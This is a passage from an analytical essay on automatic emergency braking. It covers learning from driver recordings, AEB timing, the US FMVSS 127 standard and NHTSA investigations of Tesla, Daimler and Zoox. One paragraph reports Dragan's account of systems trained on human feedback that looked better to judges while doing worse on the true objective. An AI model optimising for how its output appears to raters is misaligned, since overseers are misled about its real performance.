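The software learns ten typical driving situations from the recordings, each with its own mix of gaps, speeds and braking, and how often one situation follows another. It then uses the recent past to estimate which situation the driver is in and how strongly that situation is associated with braking. If the result is above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means braking, it infers that the driver's foot is on the brake. The results don't show how far ahead the software could predict braking, because it infers only what the driver is doing now.

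On average, the software correctly identified 83% of the moments when drivers were braking and 97% of the moments when they weren't. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 89%, but that figure is hard to trust because overall accuracy should lie between the other two rates, and for one driver the paper reports 77% overall alongside 88% and 96%. The drivers braked only 4.5% of the time on average. At that rate, only about 60% of the moments the software labels as braking would be correct.

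The drivers differed widely in how much they braked. One had a foot on the brake for 1.43% of the time spent following other vehicles, and another for 12.27%. These figures don't measure how early the drivers braked, and a higher figure does not necessarily mean a more cautious driver. Someone who keeps a long gap can often slow down by lifting off the accelerator, while someone who follows closely has to brake whenever the car ahead does. The drivers also chose their own routes, so some may have met more traffic.

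The yes-or-no label also hides other differences. The average and late drivers' responses to the man at the kerb would both count as "no brake", and the cautious driver's light touch on the pedal would get the same label as an emergency stop.

If designers train one model on all drivers, early braking can distort its predictions. A model trained mostly on early brakers will predict that a driver who usually brakes late will brake 60 metres before a stopped car. If he is distracted, the warning system may stay silent because the model predicts that he is about to brake. A model trained only on his driving would avoid that mistake, but it would treat his late braking as normal.

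### Copying recorded driving

In imitation learning, the software learns from recorded scenes and what the driver did in each one to produce similar commands in new scenes. Training usually adjusts the software until its commands are, on average, as close as possible to the drivers'. If two drivers respond differently to the same scene, the closest single command may lie between theirs.

Averaging the braking of different drivers sometimes does no harm. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h is 60 metres from a stopped queue. A cautious driver starts braking at once and needs 1.6 m/s². A late driver waits until the queue is 20 metres away and needs 4.8 m/s². Software that averages their braking at each point on the road would brake at 0.8 m/s² for the first 40 metres and 3.2 m/s² for the last 20. It would stop in the same place as both drivers.

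The average is dangerous when the drivers are carrying out different plans. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h again, and a cyclist is about to cross the road 40 metres ahead. The cyclist will enter the car's path in 4 seconds and leave it a second later. The cautious driver brakes at 4 m/s² to let the cyclist go first. The late driver sees that he will get there first and keeps his speed. The software brakes at the average of the two:

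| Response | Braking | Where the car is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver | 4 m/s² | Stops 16 m short of the crossing point | Cyclist passes in front |
| Late driver | None | Clears the crossing point after 3.2 s | Cyclist passes behind |
| Average of the two | 2 m/s² | Reaches the crossing point after 4.1 s | Car hits the cyclist at about 21 km/h |

Both drivers were safe, and neither would have chosen the average of their two responses. The software could still correct itself halfway through a weak stop with a cyclist about to cross, but neither driver had recorded that situation.

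Designers can avoid this by having the software learn several separate responses and commit to one. The car would then give way like the cautious driver or go first like the one who brakes late. Someone still has to decide which response it should choose, or how often it should choose each.

Early braking also affects the data the software learns from. If the two Michigan drivers mentioned above had spent equal time following other vehicles, the frequent braker would supply about 90% of their combined braking data. Software trained on those clips would mostly copy one person. Recordings from only cautious drivers would contain few examples of what to do when a child appears 15 metres ahead, because these drivers rarely get into emergencies. They may also brake because of something the sensors didn't record, such as a ball rolling between two parked cars. The software might then learn to brake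 beside all parked cars.

### Inferring what the driver wants

Software can try to work out what drivers are trying to achieve instead of copying what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the software receives recorded driving and an assumption about how people make choices, usually that they do roughly what best serves their own goals. It then looks for the objective that best explains the recordings, such as a set of weights for safety, comfort and delay. The car can use that objective to plan its driving, even in scenes that nobody recorded.

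In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) explains why engineers turned to methods like this. Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and spent one day a week at Waymo for six years, asks how anyone would write down an objective for a self-driving car that covers passenger comfort or the requirement that it "should drive in a way that doesn't freak people out". She adds that crossing a double line is technically illegal in California, but people would sometimes want the car to do it. Researchers used to assume that they could write the objective down. They now try to learn it from people and to have the system remain uncertain about what it has learned.

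Most drivers would struggle to say how hard they brake for a man near the kerb, or why, but their driving contains that information. A designer who tried to write a rule for every such scene would leave many out. These are good reasons to learn at least part of the objective from human driving.

The information is hard to extract, though, because a driver's braking depends on what they believe as well as what they value. Suppose pedestrians like the man with the phone step out 1% of the time. The cautious driver brakes for him. If the software assumes that she knows the true risk, it will infer that her threshold is below 1%. But she might believe that the risk is 3% and have a threshold of 2%, in which case the software has mistaken her overestimate of the risk for a lower threshold. A car that combined the inferred threshold with an accurate estimate of the risk would brake for the man,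 although she wouldn't if she knew the true risk.

The behaviour of the driver who brakes late is just as ambiguous. He may think a 1% risk is acceptable, or he may not have noticed the man.

Dragan doesn't think learning from people has solved the problem. She describes research on a task whose true objective was known. After training on human feedback, the system looked better to the people judging it but did worse on that objective. She blames such failures partly on human irrationality and partly on people not seeing everything that matters. For example, passengers rating a ride can feel a needless jolt but may not notice that the car passed a row of parked cars too fast, so training on their ratings could make the car smoother but more dangerous.

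### One emergency brake for three drivers

Differences between drivers also matter when a human is driving and the car brakes only in an emergency. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, and its AEB is set to act at a time to collision of 1.8 seconds, when the gap is 25 metres:

| Driver | Normally starts braking at | Time to collision then | Braking needed | AEB would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
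| Cautious | 60 m | 4.3 s | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 s after she would |
| Average | 35 m | 2.5 s | 2.8 m/s² | 0.7 s after they would |
| Late | 20 m | 1.4 s | 4.8 m/s² | 0.4 s before he would |

If the cautious driver relied on this system, she would think it braked frighteningly late. The average driver would probably see it as a sensible backup. The late driver would find it intrusive, because it would brake just before he would have, even though he was paying attention.

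The maker could adjust AEB's timing to suit each driver, but a driver's habits are a poor guide to when AEB should act, because the system exists for the occasions when he fails to brake as usual. On a dry road, the car can stop from 50 km/h in 19 metres, so AEB could wait until 20 metres, where the late driver usually brakes, and still have one metre to spare. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres, so AEB would have to act well before he normally does.

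Carmakers can also give automated vehicles different driving styles. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of Mobileye, the company behind RSS, told Berk that its software could make a sports car drive more aggressively and a minivan put more emphasis on safety. Such differences seem unobjectionable in how quickly a car pulls away from a light. They are harder to defend in how it brakes for pedestrians, because the buyer chooses the style while pedestrians bear much of the risk. A company could let customers choose how the ride feels but have every model use the same threshold for braking for pedestrians.

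### Two objections to learning from drivers

Some critics think that even excellent recordings would not be enough. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, list three difficulties for any approach that expects a car to deduce correct behaviour from a large number of examples:

1. Developers would struggle to collect enough good examples, because collisions are rare and no set of recordings can cover every possibility.
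2. The car would not learn the values or principles behind the behaviour, so it would have none to apply in a new situation.
3. The car could not explain or justify its decisions, which matters when a court has to decide who was at fault.

Developers can reduce the first difficulty by staging or simulating rare events, but they then have to decide what the car should do in each one, so less of its behaviour comes from real drivers. The second difficulty is a strong objection to imitation but a weaker one to inverse reinforcement learning, which produces an objective that the car can apply to new scenes, although that objective may be wrong. The third depends on the form of the objective, because lawyers could read and dispute a short list of weights but not millions of numbers inside a neural network.

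Reed and colleagues would have government bodies define the objective, with input from citizens, and let it differ between regions. Developers could still learn from recordings how to achieve it.

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) share Gabriel's objection that what people do doesn't show what they ought to do, which would apply even if the recordings were perfect. They explicitly extend this objection to inverse reinforcement learning used alone.

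Kim and colleagues reject the premise, which a designer might add in reply, that machines ought to reflect how people behave. Their reason is that people often behave badly. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians. If it had been trained on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. Similarly, a company that trains its cars only on careful drivers must first decide what counts as careful driving.

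Kim and colleagues then try to settle a braking case without observing drivers at all. A pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely. Their principle is that one person's plan must not be incompatible with another person's legitimate plans, unless that person consents. They apply it in two steps:

- **If the driver brakes**, a crash from behind is possible but not certain. The driver can rationally believe that the person behind will be unharmed, so braking is permissible.
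- **If the driver doesn't brake**, the pedestrian will certainly die or suffer serious injury. That is incompatible with whatever the pedestrian was planning to do, so not braking is wrong.

The driver must therefore brake, and Kim and colleagues see "little point" in sampling what drivers do or think in such situations. Their conclusion is plausible, but the argument depends on the difference between a certain harm and a possible one. It would seem to require braking even if braking had a 90% chance of killing someone in the car behind. It also doesn't help with the man at the kerb. He will probably stay where he is, so a driver can rationally believe that keeping the same speed is compatible with the man's plans. The principle would permit all three drivers' responses.

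To choose between permissible actions, Kim and colleagues would use another of their principles, which is to pick the action with the greatest expected benefit to everyone affected. They agree that facts about drivers matter here. Pulling out of a side street without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it, but in some places drivers expect it and make allowances. A related paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds that designers can also treat people's preferences as facts when estimating benefits, without adopting popular opinion as an ethical principle.

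This seems the right way to use recordings. They can help to estimate p, B and C by showing how often pedestrians step out, how quickly following drivers react and how much passengers dislike a jolt. Like crash data, though, they can't show how to weigh one harm against another, or whether the late driver's indifference to a 1% risk is acceptable.

### The automated car as the cautious driver

A company that can adjust its car's caution has to choose a setting. Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions" about automated vehicles. By changing the settings, he said, engineers can produce driving that is too reckless, too cautious, or natural and humanlike. Mobileye can also match the style of local drivers, but he doesn't think that means it should. He wants regulators to decide whether they like how people drive in their city today.

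People often worry that other drivers will run into the back of a car with cautious settings, and early evidence gave this some support. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars had been in 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions. In 15 of the 16, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo had been driving straight and was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic or a traffic control such as a red light. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goodall, which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections probably contributed.

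More recent results differ. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Smart Cities Dive reports the study's overall crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

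The crash counts are still small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes for the driverless cars in about 50 million miles, and only some of those were rear-end crashes. The study also left out freeways.

These results help explain why automated cars can seem prone to being rear-ended. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers are rear-ended 100 times and rear-end someone else 100 times. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would be rear-ended about 60 times and rear-end someone else about 9 times. They would be the car in front in 87% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 50% for human drivers, even though they were struck less often. A high share of crashes in which the automated car is struck may only mean that it rarely hits anyone else.

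Jang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Excluding Waymo, the ratio for automated cars was about seven to one, but that estimate is very uncertain because there were so few crashes. Both Jang and Teoh et al. used crash reports that operators file with NHTSA, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

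The 40% reduction is harder to reconcile with Goodall's finding. The cars in Goodall's study were older, and software may have improved since. The studies also counted different crashes. Teoh and colleagues included only those they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. When the automated vehicle was stationary, only 14% of incidents met or might have met that standard. Waymo estimates that 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. So hesitant stopping could still cause more light bumps from behind, even if serious rear-end crashes have become rarer.

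These rates don't show whether early, gentle braking causes the difference. Jang considers whether abrupt braking causes drivers to hit automated cars. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and Jang concludes that the data doesn't show such an effect. The comparison is weak evidence against one, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

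Physics gives a clearer answer for a single stop. Suppose two cars are doing 50 km/h, and the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds after the car in front, at 6 m/s². The gap needed to avoid a collision depends heavily on how the car in front stops:

| Braking by the car in front | Distance it takes to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.5 m |
| 4.8 m/s² | 20 m | 17 m |
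| 8 m/s² | 12 m | 25 m |

A driver following 15 metres behind would be safe only if the car in front braked early and gently. This is a reason for the driver in front to brake cautiously whenever she would have had to stop anyway. German law also treats her more leniently than someone who stops sharply, since it forbids braking without a compelling reason only when the braking is hard.

A cautious driver also slows down for many pedestrians who never step out, and each time there is a small chance that the driver behind is looking away. If that driver takes 4 seconds to respond instead of 1.5, even her gentlest stop requires a gap of about 18 metres. If the chance of a crash from behind were one in a million for each gentle slowdown and one in 10,000 for each hard stop, slowing early would reduce the total number of rear-end crashes only if more than one in 100 slowdowns replaced a hard stop.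 That may well be true outside a school, but it probably isn't on an empty street where she brakes for every parked car. There, a driver who has followed her for six streets may also have stopped taking her brake lights seriously.

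## What regulators test and what they treat as a defect

In the United States, NHTSA judges automated braking in two ways. It sets tests that new cars must be able to pass, which specify exactly what a car must do in a few situations. It also investigates systems already on the road that may be defective. These investigations can cover any situation, but they usually begin only after something has gone wrong.

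### What the US standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), the AEB standard due to take effect in 2029, starts with a general requirement that the system must brake when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. For a pedestrian, the range is 10 to 73 km/h.

The standard then describes track tests in which the car must not touch the target at all:

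| Target | Speed of the car (km/h) | Does the driver also brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10 to 80 | No |
| Stopped vehicle | 70 to 100 | Yes |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 | No |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 70 to 100 | Yes |
| Vehicle that brakes 12 to 40 m ahead | 50 or 80 | Tested both ways |
| Adult crossing the road | 10 to 60 | No |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 | No |
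| Adult standing in the road | 10 to 55 | No |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10 to 65 | No |

Above 80 km/h, the tester presses the brake pedal one second after the car's warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². News reports often leave this out and describe the rule as requiring cars to avoid contact at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). If the warning comes 3 seconds before impact at 100 km/h, the car is 83 metres from the stopped vehicle at the warning and 56 metres away when the tester brakes. The tester's braking alone would need 98 metres to stop the car, so the car has to increase the braking to about 7 m/s².

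At 80 km/h and below, the car must be able to avoid the collision without the driver's help. From 80 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², it needs 42 metres to stop, so it must respond at least 1.9 seconds before impact.

The child test resembles the sudden obstacles discussed earlier. Two parked cars hide a child-sized mannequin, which then crosses at 5 km/h. The mannequin takes about 1.6 seconds to get from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. A car doing 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time and needs 19 to stop, so it can just stop in time. If the mannequin moved at 3 m/s, like a running child, the car would have only about 10 metres and could not. Choosing 5 km/h therefore limited the standard to a child who walks out. The tester also sets the car's speed, so the result can't show whether 50 km/h was too fast for a street with parked cars.

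FMVSS 127 doesn't allow manufacturers to provide a switch that turns such a system off, though a driver who habitually brakes late might want one. There are exceptions for police vehicles and for a few situations such as towing. Manufacturers may offer different settings, but the car has to pass the tests in all of them.

### Two tests for needless braking

The standard also has two tests in which the car should keep going. In one, it drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 mm thick. The plate is harmless but can reflect radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run both tests at 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking. The car fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking beyond any the driver applies.

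That limit is about 2.5 m/s², so a car may still slow down for the plate. A car that braked at 2 m/s² for three seconds would slow by 22 km/h and still pass.

These tests can detect a system that always mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but they are very unlikely to detect one that occasionally brakes needlessly. The hypothetical system from the section on thresholds made one needless emergency stop in about 28 hours of driving, or 100,000 seconds. Each test run lasts about five seconds, so a needless stop would occur in about one run in 20,000.

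The test conditions also exclude some apparent causes of needless braking. Truck drivers have reported false activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. Under FMVSS 127, the car drives straight, in dry weather, with no bridge or sign overhead and nothing standing within 7.4 metres of its path unless the test calls for it. Testers also avoid driving towards a low sun. These conditions make the test repeatable, which matters because American carmakers certify their own cars, but a car that brakes needlessly for overpasses can still pass.

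In its 2024 rule, NHTSA considered two alternatives to the false-activation tests for limiting needless braking: having makers document their development process and having cars store data. It kept the track tests, although stored data could have been much more informative if it showed what cars had braked for in ordinary traffic.

### Animals, debris and the car behind

FMVSS 127 defines AEB as a system that responds to "vehicles, objects, and road users", which is broad enough to include a tyre and arguably a deer. But the braking requirements mention only vehicles ahead and pedestrians. No test uses an animal, a cyclist or debris, and the standard forbids testing on a surface that has debris on it. A car can therefore comply even if it never brakes for a moose, or if it brakes as hard for a squirrel as for a child.

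No test puts a vehicle behind the car either, so a car that stops hard from 80 km/h passes whether or not its software would have detected a van 10 metres back. The standard limits C, the harm that braking causes, only indirectly, through the 0.25 g of braking it allows at the steel plate and between the parked cars.

FMVSS 127 also doesn't have to specify how likely a collision must be before the car brakes. In the no-contact tests, a collision is certain unless the car brakes, and in the other two tests it is impossible. The standard doesn't test the hard decisions on real roads, such as whether to brake for a man at the kerb who has a 1% chance of stepping out.

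Carmakers that sell in Europe or Japan must also meet UN Regulation 152, a separate standard for emergency braking in cars, so one system may have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, has fought FMVSS 127 since NHTSA issued it in May 2024. It asked the agency to reconsider and then sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to the National Law Review. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, said in November 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". Two years later he warned that without substantial changes the standard will make driving unpredictable and erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a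 French version of a Reuters report. The Alliance also calls the 100 km/h requirement unrealistic.

There is a physical reason to take the warning about erratic driving seriously. A driver can avoid a stopped vehicle by steering round it, and at higher speeds can leave this until later than braking. Moving 2 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second at any speed, while the time needed to stop rises with speed:

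| Speed | Latest moment to start braking | Latest moment to start steering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.4 s before impact | 1.0 s before impact |
| 80 km/h | 1.9 s before impact | 1.0 s before impact |
| 100 km/h | 2.2 s before impact | 1.0 s before impact |

Suppose a driver doing 80 km/h approaches a stopped bus and plans to steer around it at the last moment. On a test track, the tester knows the driver won't steer, but on the road the car can't predict whether the driver will. To be able to stop in time, it must start braking up to 0.9 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer around the bus. Some of those stops will be needless by the collision test, because the driver would have missed the bus.

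This argument is weaker at 100 km/h, the speed the Alliance complains about, because the driver in those tests has already braked, which is good evidence that he doesn't plan to pull out and pass. It is strongest at 80 km/h, where the driver hasn't braked. Even then, the software could check for signs that he is about to pull out, such as an indicator or the first movement of the steering wheel. Needless braking is most likely for drivers who pull out very late without signalling.

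NHTSA replied to the petitions in November 2024 with minor clarifications and left the main requirements in place. It pointed out that the rule doesn't specify when or how hard a car must brake, so carmakers can choose gentle, early braking or hard, late braking. But with the brakes assumed here, no car can start braking later than 1.9 seconds before impact at 80 km/h, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

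Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argues against the carmakers. It said in January 2025 that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible, and that performance differed widely between models. If some cars can pass, the standard can be met, but a pass shows only that a car brakes in time on a track. The carmakers' claim is about how often such a car would brake needlessly on the road. Settling it would require measuring both timely and needless braking on the same model.

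### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Some outlets reported the extension as already decided, including FenderBender in the title of *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, although the article itself refers to a notice of proposed rulemaking. Jacob (2026) explains in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the existing deadlines stand unless the agency completes the rulemaking.

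NHTSA gave two main reasons. Its preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars found that current systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It was also concerned that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and would have to stop selling them. Land Line reports that Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

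Safety advocates called the proposal an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek. The test results can support either side, since a car that hits a pedestrian mannequin in the dark is a reason both to give its maker more time and to want the standard soon. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB, so those figures are meant to measure only the extra benefit of better systems, which a delay would forgo.

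There is no comparable public figure for the injuries that needless braking would cause. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency is inviting data on whether unexpected braking poses significant safety risks. The agency is right to ask. If carmakers have records of needless stops and what followed, they could use those records to estimate C, which would be more persuasive than predicting that drivers will be frustrated.

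### Tesla: 25,900 reports and no crashes

NHTSA also judges braking by investigating possible defects. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or upgrade to a more detailed engineering analysis. The maker can recall the vehicles at any stage.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an evaluation that had run for more than four years. It covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints were about sudden slowing with adaptive cruise control engaged, not about AEB, which is a separate function. The agency received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or about 25,900 in total after removing duplicates.

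A typical complaint described a car that lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

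NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Tesla did not have to do anything further.

The gap between cars helps explain why nobody crashed. If the driver behind slows down in the same way after a delay, the gap shrinks by the loss of speed multiplied by the delay. A loss of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds would shrink it by about 13 metres. A driver following one second behind at 70 mph has 31 metres, which is enough unless he looks away for about three and a half seconds or more.

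If each of the 25,900 reports describes one typical event, the true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 8,600 events, with 95% confidence, even though none of the reports involved a crash. The previous section's made-up chance of being hit from behind in a hard stop, one in 10,000, is below that limit, so the Tesla data can't rule it out. But many drivers probably never reported the braking, while a crash would have been hard to ignore, so the real rate per event may have been much lower.

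The drivers also kept the hazard low by overriding the braking within a few seconds. A robotaxi would have nobody to press the accelerator, so a company designing one shouldn't be much reassured by the Tesla decision, even if its software makes the same mistake equally often.

### Daimler: a smaller slowdown, but 24 crashes

By contrast, NHTSA has escalated its investigation of Daimler's trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, whose AEB may brake for objects that aren't there. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in May 2023. By October 2025 it had reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury, and one a death. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which was still open in late 2026.

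Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph, less than in the typical Tesla complaint. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind would lose about 3.4 metres of following distance, which is hardly ever dangerous. But some of the early complaints described trucks that came to a complete stop in the lane. If a truck brakes from 65 mph to a standstill, the same driver loses about 44 metres. A system's needless braking can therefore be mild in the typical case while a few severe events cause most of the harm, and a designer who estimated C from the typical case would then set it much too low.

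Braking a truck can also be dangerous when no vehicle is behind it. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose emergency brakes came on for no reason on a snowy highway in Michigan. Her truck jackknifed and nearly hit a median. A 5 mph slowdown that is harmless on a dry road might start a skid on snow.

According to the Daimler document, trucks with a different emergency braking system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims than other trucks of the same models. This comparison is better evidence of needless braking than complaints alone. The drivers and roads were presumably similar, so the difference probably comes from the braking systems. It doesn't prove that OnGuard was better, because a system can also avoid needless braking by braking less often for everything, and the claims don't show how many real hazards each system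 missed.

### Zoox: braking for a cyclist and for a motorcycle

The third case involved very few vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its cars. Each motorcyclist suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

Zoox described both crashes in the chronology it filed with its recall. In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a motorcyclist was speeding up, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox car braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

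These were different mistakes. The one in San Francisco was a bad prediction, and braking made things worse because it closes the gap faster when someone is approaching from behind. B, the harm that braking averts, was probably negative, so no probability would have justified the stop. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the company's crash report, gives the car's speed as 7 mph. At 8 m/s², a car stops from that speed in about 0.4 seconds, before most riders could react.

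In Las Vegas, the car braked hard for a real cyclist beside it. Zoox said in its recall notice, as the agency quotes it, that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously". Whether such braking is over-cautious depends on how likely the cyclist is to swerve and who is behind the car, so competent drivers might disagree about it.

In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), NHTSA asked for much of the information that the threshold rule requires. It asked how confident the software was in its predictions of other people's paths, which bears on p, and how the braking avoided collisions or made them less severe, which is B. It was worried about road users behind the vehicle who could not reasonably anticipate a sudden stop, and the danger to them is a large part of C. It also asked, for each month, how many miles were driven and how many times the software braked at more than 0.4 g.

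That last number would be useful to other designers, but NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the case, doesn't give it. The agency concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions. That would be one collision per 100 hard stops if the cars had braked hard 400 times, but one per 10,000 if they had done so 40,000 times, and the right threshold might then be a hundred times lower.

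All four collisions involved what the agency calls a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. When Zoox recalled 258 driving systems on 13 March 2025, it had already fixed the software. It had updated its test fleet with safety drivers in July 2024 and its driverless cars that November.

Zoox had argued throughout that neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety, because the situations were rare and low in severity. It wrote that it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency. The two sides never publicly agreed on how much needless braking makes a defect, so companies still can't learn the threshold from the documents.

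### Crashes and justification

The three cases look odd side by side if one expects the regulator to act against the least justified braking:

| | Tesla | Daimler trucks | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or systems | 695,000 | 250,000 | 258 |
| Reports | About 25,900 | 347 | 4 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1.4 | 16 |
| Crashes | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Was something there? | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, in both crashes that opened the case |
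| Outcome by late 2026 | Closed with no action by Tesla | Upgraded, still open | Recall |

Whether people had crashed explains the outcomes of these cases far better than whether the braking was justified. Tesla's cars produced about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as Daimler's trucks, and drivers said the cars braked for nothing, which is wrong under the collision test, the driver test and the harm test. NHTSA still closed the case. Zoox's car in Las Vegas braked for a real cyclist, which could be defended as protecting someone, but that case ended in a recall.

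It is reasonable for a safety agency to concentrate on the systems that hurt people. Every braking system makes some needless stops, so a regulator that treated each one as a defect would have to recall every car with AEB. But a designer would be mistaken to read the closing of the Tesla case as approval of the braking, because it shows only that NHTSA found little harm from it.

Designers can still learn something about C from these decisions. NHTSA counted both motorcyclists' collisions against Zoox, although one rider was trying to overtake, the other was riding between lanes, and a German court might have blamed either of them. The regulator may therefore fully count harm to reckless followers, even if a company discounts it when setting its threshold.

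Zoox satisfied the agency partly with data showing that the hard-braking incidents had stopped after the update. A car could achieve that by predicting cyclists' movements better or by ignoring more cyclists. Telling these apart also requires knowing how the new software responds to cyclists who do pull out, which the closing document doesn't mention.

In April 2025, Zoox reported a later collision to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in which a cyclist on an electric bike veered in front of one of its cars at a junction in San Francisco. Zoox wrote that the car "appropriately braked hard" but could not avoid contact. This suggests that the updated software still braked for cyclists, though it is the company's own account of one event. Zoox had called hard braking for a cyclist in Las Vegas unnecessary. The most obvious difference is that the San Francisco cyclist swerved, but in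 both cases the software had to select a response before it was clear whether the cyclist would do so.

A company can also get into trouble if its car may have been too incautious. NHTSA asked whether Waymo's car had been careful enough near the school in Santa Monica. If a designer responds to the Zoox recall by raising the threshold for braking near cyclists, the car may have fewer rear-end crashes but hit more cyclists. Investigating each kind of crash separately won't reveal the best balance unless somebody adds up the harm from both.

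NHTSA doesn't use one boundary for hard braking either. It asked Zoox to count stops above 0.4 g, while FMVSS 127 fails a car if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g in the steel plate test. The first threshold selects events for investigators to study, and the second sets a limit for passing the test. A designer can't use either to determine how hard a needless stop may be before it becomes a defect.

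### What complaints leave out

Most of the evidence in the Tesla and Daimler cases came from voluntary reports, and publicity affects how many people report. NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. The agency had 314 complaints when the case opened and 1,182 when it closed, so nearly three quarters arrived after the investigation became public. Some of the drivers who filed these later complaints had probably experienced the braking long before and only then learned where to report it.

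Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. The agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The software updates Tesla released in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking may well have worked, but owners may also have got used to the problem, stopped using cruise control or sold their cars.

The number of reports also depends on whose records are counted. Tesla held about 22 times as many reports as the regulator had received directly, and Daimler held about 11 times as many. Someone relying on the 32 complaints sent to NHTSA about the trucks would have known of three crashes instead of 24. A manufacturer that kept poor records might look safer than one that logged every call.

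The Daimler document lists one fatal incident but zero fatalities, and 13 incidents with injuries but only eight injured people. These discrepancies may reflect what the agency was able to confirm, but they make the figures unsuitable for precise comparisons.

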